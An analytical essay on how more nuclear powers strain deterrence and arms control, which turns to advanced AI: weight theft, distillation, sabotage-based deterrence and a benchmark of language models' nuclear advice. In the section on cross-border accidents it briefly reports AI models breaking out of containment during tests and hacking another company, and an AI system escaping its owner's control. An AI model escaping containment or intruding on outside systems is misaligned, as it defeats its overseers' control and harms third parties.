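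A second rival still matters if two attackers could destroy more of a state's weapons than one could. For example, a state might have 300 missiles in silos whose locations its rivals know, and each rival might have 300 warheads to spare. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and have a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, one rival could attack 150 silos, leaving about 165 missiles. Two rivals together could attack all 300, leaving about 30. Submarines that neither rival can find would be as safe from two attackers as from one.

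Parity also matters more to a government that plans to destroy its enemies' weapons before they can fire. It needs warheads to target both rivals' forces, and both rivals will see those warheads as a threat. Three nuclear powers can therefore avoid the trap described in the proof if they hide enough of their weapons and settle for being able to retaliate.

### What a third power can do in a crisis

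In *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a study for US Strategic Command, Astorino-Courtois (2021) argued that adding a third major power leaves the basic logic of deterrence intact but increases the kinds of problem from one to four. She used a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. If Russia had no stake in the fighting, the United States would only have to deter China. If Russia were waiting for an opening, the United States would also have to deter it from joining in. If Russia and the United States were already in a separate conflict over Ukraine, the United States would have to keep China and Russia from coordinating.

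Always planning for the worst case can also be dangerous. If US commanders treated Russia as China's partner when Russia meant to stay out of a conflict, their preparations might draw it in.

The prospect of a third state joining in can also prevent a war. The political scientist Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that systems of three great powers should be peaceful for this reason. If one power conquered another, the third would face a much stronger neighbour, so it would have to help the victim. An aggressor that expected this would not attack. Nuclear weapons weaken the argument, because a third state that can retaliate against anyone has less to fear from a stronger neighbour and would put its own cities at risk by joining the war.

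A third state may prefer to stay out and let its rivals ruin each other. If two states with 1,000 warheads each fired 900 of them in a war, a bystander with 200 would go from being the weakest of the three to the strongest. This gives the larger states a reason to avoid war, and to hold warheads in reserve if they do fight. It also gives the bystander less reason to mediate. But the bystander would probably lose more from the fallout, smoke and collapse of trade after a full nuclear war than it gained, so it is more likely to benefit from a long conventional war or an expensive arms race between the other two.

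An aggressive third state could try to provoke a war between two others, for example by attacking one and making the other look responsible. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war. The plan works only if the victim blames the wrong state and retaliates before learning the truth. If the chance of misplaced blame is 20 per cent, and the chance that the victim then retaliates too soon is 10 per cent, the plan has a 2 per cent chance of success. The state behind it also risks being discovered and destroyed, so the plan makes sense only for a government with very little to lose. No state is known to have tried it with a nuclear weapon.

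South Africa had a milder plan for its six bombs. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would reveal the bombs, and test one if necessary, to make Western governments intervene. A small arsenal can be useful in this way even if it could never win a war. The plan would not have required any deception, but it could have drawn both superpowers into a regional war.

### Knowing who attacked

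Satellites can detect where a missile is launched, so a state would usually know who had fired one from land. It might not know who had fired a missile from a submarine in an ocean that several navies patrol, smuggled a bomb into a port, or disabled its warning satellites with a cyberattack.

When several states could have carried out an attack, the victim's existing suspicion of its main rival can outweigh evidence against another state. Suppose an unidentified submarine destroys a naval base. The victim initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its main rival was responsible, a 15 per cent chance that a second rival was, and a 5 per cent chance that someone else was. Investigators then find debris that an attack by the second rival would be four times as likely to leave as an attack by anyone else. The main rival is still the most likely culprit, at 55 per cent, with the second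 at 41 per cent. Retaliating against the main rival would therefore carry a 45 per cent chance of attacking a state that was not responsible. Waiting for better evidence would avoid that mistake, but if governments always waited, disguised attacks would be less risky for the attacker.

The target of an attack can also be unclear. American land-based missiles fired at North Korea would fly over Russia, whose officers would have only minutes to work out where the missiles were going. Two states alone could have a similar misunderstanding, but a third creates more opportunities for one.

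Advance notice can prevent some of these errors. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports that the United States and Russia notify each other before launching certain missiles, as do China and Russia, but that the United States and China have no such agreement. The United States and Russia also run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, the US centre used its link to reassure Russian leaders that American forces were not going on alert against them. A separate link for every pair would require 3 links among three states and 36 among nine. That number is manageable, but persuading governments to trust the messages in a crisis is harder.

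### One defender and two challengers

In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) used game theory to examine when a second opponent makes deterrence fail. In the model, a state that wants to keep things as they are (the defender) faces two challengers. The first challenger can do nothing or make a demand, which the defender can comply with or resist. If the defender resists, the first challenger either backs down or presses on into a conflict, which the second challenger may join. If the defender complies, the second challenger can make its own demand, and the defender must again comply or resist.

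Zagare assumed four types of defender, three types of first challenger and three types of second challenger, which makes 36 combinations. In half of them, the defender would rather fight than give in to the first challenger. If the defender resists, a hesitant first challenger backs down, a determined one presses on, and a cautious one presses on only if it expects the second challenger to join. The table shows how often deterrence succeeds when all three states know one another's preferences.

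| First challenger | Defender would fight | Defender would give in |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Determined | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Cautious | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Deterrence succeeds in 26 of the 36 combinations, or 72 per cent, compared with three of four in the version with only one challenger. Some types of state are more common than others, so these figures are not probabilities, but they suggest that the second challenger makes less difference than one might expect. By Zagare's count, the second challenger's type matters in only four combinations, all with a cautious first challenger and a defender who would give in. He concluded, to his surprise, that the defender should concentrate on the first challenger, since the second cannot act if the first stays quiet.

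The second challenger becomes more important when the states are unsure of one another's intentions. If a cautious challenger rates fighting alone as 10 points worse than backing down, and fighting alongside a partner as 5 points better, it should press on when it thinks the chance of help is above two-thirds. A public show of friendship between two challengers could raise its estimate past that threshold. Zagare found the greatest danger where the defender's threat and the first challenger's threat are both only moderately believable. He expected this to happen when a rising challenger is about as strong as the defender, which could be the case with China and the United States.

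The result assumes that the two challengers act independently and that the second moves only after the first. If they plan together, Zagare thinks the older theory of two-sided deterrence applies, and a planned joint attack would prevent the defender from dealing with them one at a time. The result also assumes that a defender willing to fight would prefer war with both challengers at once to conceding to the first. For a nuclear-armed state, that could mean preferring its own destruction to a limited concession. Zagare acknowledged that he did not know how well the conclusion would hold without this assumption. *Two Against One* (Zagare, 2024), a journal version, again describes challengers that act independently.

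### The claim that no arrangement is stable

*Asymmetric Core* (2026), by the US Air Force staff office AFSTRAT A5, is more pessimistic. It considers three major nuclear powers and a group of regional ones, and concludes that the regional powers make simultaneous, global stability "mathematically impossible". Zagare's states choose separately, but this analysis uses cooperative game theory, in which players form coalitions and share the gains. The core is the set of ways to divide those gains that no coalition could improve on by breaking away. The paper argues that regional nuclear powers leave the core empty, so some group of states always has a reason to upset any arrangement.

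Whether a core is empty depends on what each coalition could obtain, and the published abstract gives neither those payoffs nor a proof. In an invented example, peace among three great powers is worth 100, to be divided among them, and any two could break away and secure 60. To prevent this, each pair must receive at least 60. Adding the three conditions counts each power's share twice, so the total must be at least 90. An equal split of 100 meets all three conditions, so the core is not empty.

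Adding a regional power can make a stable division impossible, depending on how much its help is worth to a pair of great powers. In this example, peace is still worth 100 to the four together. If the regional power's help would raise what any two great powers could secure from 60 to 80, it would have to receive at least 40 to keep every such coalition from gaining by breaking away. That would leave 60 for the three great powers, who need at least 90 between them because any two can secure 60 without help. But if its help would raise the 60 only to 65, the four can settle on 32 for each great power and 4 for the regional one.

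*Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) presents a related model of power contests in which some players add more strength to a coalition than others. It finds that the core of the three-player game, meaning the divisions of resources that no coalition can profitably overturn, can take eight forms and contains at most six divisions. Unequal strength alone therefore does not rule out stability. The model has no regional powers, so it does not directly refute the Air Force claim.

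Nuclear deterrence also makes it harder for a coalition to take what it wants. If each great power can protect its third of the 100 by threatening retaliation, two of them cannot secure more than about 67 by combining against the third, so an equal division is stable. Even if the core were empty, meaning that some coalition could do better than any proposed division, war would not be inevitable, because states may keep changing partners without fighting. A real source of trouble in the model is that a regional state can offer its help to whichever great power gives it the most in return.

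### Why more parties make agreement harder

Every additional party makes it harder to find terms that everyone accepts. If each state has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them accept it is 81 per cent with two states, 73 per cent with three and 39 per cent with nine. Negotiators can revise the draft to satisfy a state that objects, but the revision may cause another state to reject it.

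The nuclear powers now disagree about whose weapons a new treaty should take into account. Washington wants China in any new treaty. Moscow insists on taking account of British and French weapons, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports. Britain, France and China are all reluctant because their arsenals are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Equal limits would let China build a far larger force, while a freeze would keep it permanently behind. The United States would have to give up 83 per cent of its stockpile to come down to China's level.

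Checking compliance also becomes harder with more states. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, let each side conduct up to 18 inspections a year, or 36 in all. If every state could inspect every other at that rate, the yearly maximum would be 108 inspections for three states and 1,296 for nine. Inspections are also riskier for some states than for others. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* argues that China relies on concealment to protect its smaller force from a first strike, so the openness that reassures Washington could help an attacker find Chinese missiles.

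In an arms agreement among three states, a response to one state's violation can also threaten a state that complied. If China broke a limit and the United States responded by deploying 500 more warheads, Russia would face those warheads too, even though it had kept to the agreement. Similarly, a missile shield that the United States builds against either China or Russia also weakens the other's ability to retaliate, which gives the two a reason to align. In May 2026 they jointly condemned Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield, the South China Morning Post reported.

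Free riding is a further problem, according to the theory of collective action that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. All states benefit from a lower risk of nuclear war, including those that do nothing to reduce it. Suppose a state loses 10 points by showing restraint, but its restraint gives every state, itself included, 6 points. If two states show restraint, each gains 2 points overall. If one then cheats, the other is left with a loss of 4 and will stop too, so the cheat gains only briefly. If nine states show restraint, each gains 44. If one of the nine cheats, it gains 48, while the other eight still gain 38 each and have good reason to continue. The cheat therefore keeps its larger gain, and other states may copy it.

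Governments can disagree about whether a state that stays out of arms cuts is free riding or acting fairly. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first because their arsenals are so much larger. Olson's theory gives that argument some support, since he expected the largest members of a group to contribute the most toward a shared benefit. The theory also suggests that agreements can last even when there are many nuclear powers. If two states account for most of the problem, they can gain from a deal that the others do not join.

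### The unilateralist's curse

Having many actors can be dangerous even if they all want the same thing. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people or states could each take an action that affects everyone, and each must judge whether it would do more good than harm. Only one of them needs to act, so the most optimistic decides for all. The more actors there are, the more likely that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits.

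A decision to resume nuclear testing would fit this description. Any nuclear-armed state could end the informal halt to tests, and others might follow. The table covers a case in which testing would be harmful overall and each state's estimate of the effect has a random error. The errors are assumed to be independent and to follow a bell curve. The columns show how large the harm is compared with the typical error.

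| States able to act | Harm equals the typical error | Harm is twice the error | Harm is three times the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 79% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 93% | 29% | 2.0% |

The curse is strong when the merits of an action are open to dispute. It therefore applies more to testing, preventive strikes or leaving a treaty than to an unprovoked nuclear attack on a great power, which would plainly be a disaster. Any of the first three could still lead to a crisis.

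If nine states shared and averaged their estimates, the typical error would fall to a third, and the chance of a mistaken test in the first column would drop from 79 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's opinion before acting alone. However, rival governments have little reason to believe one another's estimates, and their errors often have a common source, such as the same faulty intelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would remove the curse but would allow the most pessimistic state to block a useful agreement.

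### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, without binding limits. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), the treaty, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further.

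President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement. President Trump rejected the offer and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that included China. In February, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement on what should follow.

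On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met as a group. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that no one can win a nuclear war. They set no limits, dates or means of verification. Xi also proposed a system for crisis communication among the three, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026).

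Eurasia Review's article describes the summit as real progress because the three powers had no joint channel in February. The Arms Control Association is more sceptical, and the record supports that view. The three countries have held a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), all five declared that no one could win a nuclear war, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

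The number of parties explains only part of this failure. Washington's insistence on including China made a replacement harder to reach, but New START had only two parties, and they could have kept to its limits while they argued about adding a third. Political disputes also stopped the other two-party talks. The United States broke off its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China suspended its talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

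Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. ECFR suggests a three-way deal on notifying one another of missile launches, and notes that China voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It also reports Jeffrey Lewis's judgement that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher it has. A voluntary promise by all three to stay below 700 would therefore restrict Beijing little. ECFR warns that such a promise could become unstable without inspections.

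### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 2026 conference

The NPT has far more parties than any treaty on the size of arsenals. Its members normally meet every five years to review it, and they decide by consensus. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. It was the third such failure in a row, and Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this had not happened before.

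Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, said the text fell short of consensus on more than one point, but that a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five nuclear-armed members disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons.

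If each of 130 states had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 27 per cent of the time. But the number of states cannot be the main reason for the recent failures, because the 2010 conference agreed on a final document when the treaty had nearly as many members. Disputes among a few governments prevented agreement at the last three conferences. They concerned a proposed conference on the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. Having more members does make it more likely that some bitter dispute will be under way when a conference meets.

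The treaty remains in force, with 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). This is the best counterexample to the claim that large numbers of states can't cooperate. The treaty's design avoided several of the usual obstacles. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text, and other states could join one by one, so no single government could hold up the rest. Members also share one inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the work of inspection grows with the number of states rather than the number of pairs of states.

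That success is less encouraging for agreements among states that already have nuclear weapons. Staying non-nuclear has few drawbacks for most members as long as their neighbours do the same. A nuclear-armed state would have to give up or expose weapons it thinks it needs, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty. The best precedent for limiting arsenals is the series of US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties that ended with New START. Those two countries could again limit most of the world's nuclear weapons without any other country joining.

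A tenth state with a few dozen warheads would have little direct effect on such a treaty, because neither Washington nor Moscow needs thousands of warheads to deter it. It could have a larger indirect effect by leading its neighbours to build more weapons. India, for example, watches both Pakistan and China, and China watches the United States. A larger Pakistani arsenal could therefore lead India to build more, which would give China another reason to refuse a limit that the United States wants. A new nuclear state would do the most damage to arms control if its main rival were already part of such a chain of rivalries.

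## When the power that spreads is advanced AI

Some strategists now apply this reasoning to advanced AI, meaning AI that would let one state seriously threaten another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give examples such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, or a system that could find missile submarines and so weaken a rival's second-strike capability. They worry most about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, because it could speed up every kind of weapons research.

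Experts disagree about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that it could not. A state could never test a disarming strike in advance, and its opponent could respond with decoys or new ways of delivering warheads. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, nuclear-armed states would stay cautious with one another but could face new enemies that are much harder to deter.

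It would still matter how many states or organisations can run an advanced AI system and decide how to use it. But theft could increase that number in a way that has no close nuclear equivalent.

### Stolen uranium, stolen designs and stolen models

Stealing highly enriched uranium leaves the owner with less of it, so a careful inventory will reveal the loss. In 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms, about a tenth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes a first bomb would need. US officials long suspected that uranium missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved it.

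Designs are easier to spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home copies of designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Pakistan needed about a decade to turn the designs into enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and Libya still hadn't produced enough when it gave up its programme in 2003.

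Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who steals a copy has the system without paying for training, the most expensive step. A study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

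| What the thief takes | Does the owner lose it? | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Yes | A bomb design and the means to build it |
| Centrifuge designs | No | Factories, uranium and years of work |
| Methods for training AI | No | Data, chips and a training run |
| Model weights | No | Chips to run the system |

Suppose two states hold a powerful AI system, and each holder has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing a copy to a new holder. If thieves can copy only the two originals, the expected number of holders after ten years is four. If they can also copy the copies, the expected number after *t* years is:

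2 × (1 + 0.1)^*t*

This comes to about five after ten years. The table shows how much the result depends on the yearly chance of theft.

| Yearly chance that a holder is copied | Holders after ten years, originals copied only | Holders after ten years, copies copied too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 12.4 |

The number of pairs of holders grows faster than the number of holders. Two holders form one pair, but if each holder has a 10 per cent chance every year of having its system stolen by a new holder, the average number of pairs after ten years is about 14. The chance that no thefts occur in that time is 12 per cent. Theft can therefore add AI holders even if no other government trains its own system, whereas a new nuclear-armed state appears only after a government has built a bomb.

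The example may overstate the danger because stolen models go out of date. If newer systems overtake each model after two years, it will have only 2.4 holders on average by then. But an outdated model would still be dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A state that steals a model also needs enough chips to compete. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, from July 2026, reports that the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, but a state with few chips can run fewer copies and will find it harder to improve the model.

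AI capabilities can spread even if no one steals a model's weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a $78 million training run would cost about $10 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. They consider these methods harder to protect than weights because employees know them and can reveal them in conversation.

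### What is publicly known about model security

For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and some dishonest employees, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. RAND concluded that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model that well, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years. It also counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing sources about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

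In May 2025 the US company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger security, designed to protect the model's weights from thieves not working for a state. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were still at or just below RAND's third security level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. But according to Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers.

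There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of either company's leading models, and the Israeli news site ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained none. This is only slightly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a government that had stolen one would probably keep quiet. Anthropic told reporters that it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. Companies that fear losing a race have reason to avoid such delays.

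The best-documented form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers rather than copying its weights. Companies often distill their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts and collecting over 16 million exchanges to distill Claude, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic κατηγορεί κινεζικά εργαστήρια για κλοπή δεδομένων* (2026). In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges over about three months to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

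US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies that month. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. Transformer says it is unclear how much of the strength of Kimi, a leading Chinese model, comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that would work before anyone had a dominant AI system. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would feel threatened because the state could dictate to them if it succeeded, or could lose control of the system. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or a wider war.

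Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because data centres are hard to defend and burying them would be slow and extremely expensive. They recommend that rivals make the arrangement safer by clarifying how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

MAIM is more like a preventive attack on a nuclear programme than like retaliation. The attacks on Iran's programme show how difficult such prevention is, since the uranium may well have survived. A finished AI model could be even harder to eliminate, because its owner can keep copies in several places. Sabotage could deprive the owner of chips and electricity, but the attacker could not be sure that every copy had been destroyed.

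In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. The claims are that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent), that China would then carry out attacks that delayed US development by at least six months (60 per cent), and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

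Adding a third state makes an attack more likely, both with and without the United States backing down afterwards. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has less hope of competing. If Russia decided independently of China, with the same probabilities, the chance that at least one of them attacked would rise from 42 to 66 per cent. The chance of an attack after which the United States backed down would rise to 40 per cent, and the chance of one after which it did not would rise to 27 per cent. In practice the two decisions would be linked, so the increases would probably be smaller.

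Additional rivals also lower the threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say an AI project can expect sabotage if any rival thinks the project's risk is unacceptable. The most frightened state therefore decides whether an attack happens, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each rival has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the risk unacceptable, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent with two rivals and 59 per cent with four.

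No one can say exactly where the threshold lies, and a state could expand its data centres gradually without ever taking a step that plainly justified an attack. Delaney replies that uncertainty can itself deter, and that rivals could begin with small attacks to show what they will not tolerate. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state may attack because it mistakenly believes a rival is close to a breakthrough. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake.

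Rivals need to see into one another's projects to judge them. This takes two intelligence efforts between two states, one in each direction, and 20 among five states. Spies with enough access to assess a project may also be able to steal it. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should not want the highest level of security, because it would stop rivals from seeing what was happening. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their plan therefore works best if security keeps out criminals but not rival intelligence services. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at roughly this level now, which leaves them exposed to every government with a skilled intelligence service.

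It is also hard to know whom to blame, because a sabotaged training run can look like one that failed by itself. Suppose 10 per cent of large runs fail through ordinary faults and another 5 per cent through sabotage. After a failure, the chance of sabotage is one in three. If there is only one rival, that is also the chance that the rival did it. With four equally likely suspects, the chance for each is only 8 per cent, so a government that retaliated against one of them would very likely be wrong.

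Sabotage may also just put a different state in the lead. If the state in second place disables the leader's project, the third may overtake both while they recover. To keep any state from dominating, states would have to be ready to sabotage each new leader, or agree on limits and check that everyone observed them.

### Accidents that cross borders

An accidental nuclear explosion would do most of its damage nearby, but an AI system that escaped its owner's control could harm people in many countries. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control rather than let a rival win. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If five holders of advanced AI each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster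 would be 41 per cent. If each kept to Compton's limit, the chance would be about one in 67,000.

Smaller failures have already happened. Transformer reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would pursue harmful aims of their own in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

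Stolen copies of an AI system would add to the risk differently from separately built systems. A copy starts with the same faults as the original, so if the original is safe, its copies may be too. But a thief might remove the safeguards, and would lack the help of the developers who know the model best.

### Language models and nuclear decisions

AI could also influence the leaders of existing nuclear powers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their officials may still use language models to analyse a crisis or draw up options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested what such models recommend.

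Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and 75 about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, or deciding whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied which real state was making the decision and the sentences describing the situation, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

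In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

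Models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order.

| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer all five times | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
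| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Although Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised this rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other models. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, the models advised against it in almost every response.

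These results are a good reason not to rely on a single answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Someone who already wanted to escalate could show a leader only that answer. If several governments used the same model, they could all receive the same bad advice in the same crisis.

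The benchmark does not show that AI advice is worse than human advice, because no human experts answered the questions. It also does not measure whether leaders would follow the advice. Real advisers can ask for more information or suggest private talks, whereas the models had to pick from a short list. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Some differences in the advice given to different states may be reasonable, since a weaker state can have more reason to make nuclear threats. The results apply only to the versions tested, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

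### The case for more than one holder

The best argument against keeping advanced AI in very few hands is that a sole owner could be more dangerous than several rivals. If AI gave one state a decisive military advantage, no other state could restrain it. The few people who controlled the system might also gain enough power at home to ignore courts and elections. Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider this a danger even in a democracy in *The Manhattan Trap*, because a race to build advanced AI would encourage secrecy and leave the public little say.

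Sole possession of advanced AI would also give rivals a reason to strike first. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would hold back only if they failed to understand the danger, did not know about the project or believed they could win the race themselves. A state that is only slightly behind has less reason to risk a war.

This could reverse the argument from pairs. Suppose a sole holder has a 3 per cent yearly chance of provoking a preventive war, while each pair of evenly matched holders has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of war. Adding a second holder would cut the yearly risk from 3 to 0.5 per cent, but it would then rise to 1.5 per cent with three holders, about 3 per cent with four and about 5 per cent with five.

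Having several holders could also protect against a single faulty system. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one such AI defeats all others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them should share humanity's values and could form alliances to protect humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligent AIs, although they acknowledge that persistent conflict among the AIs could destroy humanity anyway.

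This conclusion depends on how many friendly systems are needed. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent, but the chance that at least three are is only 7 per cent, lower than the original 10 per cent. The conclusion also depends on the systems being independent. Ten stolen copies of one model would probably all be friendly or all be hostile, so theft would increase the number of holders without adding much protection.

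Stealing AI models could still prevent one state or system from dominating the rest. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader wins if it can attack before its rival has caught up and prepared a defence. Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the rival is 60 days behind and needs another 3 days to prepare its defence. The leader can attack on day 30, well before the rival's defence is ready on day 63. If the rival steals the leader's AI model and cuts its delay to 15 days, its defence is ready on day 18, before the leader can attack. Delaney similarly suggests that China might see no need for sabotage if it could keep stealing American models.

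These are good arguments for having two or three closely matched holders rather than one, but much weaker ones for letting powerful models spread to dozens of governments or to groups with no territory to threaten in return. Fearon's concern about biological and chemical weapons applies especially to such groups, which could obtain models through theft as easily as a state did.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

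A nuclear test shows other governments that a state can build a bomb, and inspectors can look for enriched uranium or plutonium before then. No comparable test shows who has advanced AI, and developers may keep their strongest models private. Axios describes a model that Anthropic trained internally and did not plan to release, although it was more capable than the company's public models. Delaney adds that the gap between rivals matters more than any fixed level of ability. A state can therefore fall behind, and lose its ability to threaten others, even if its own AI is as capable as before.

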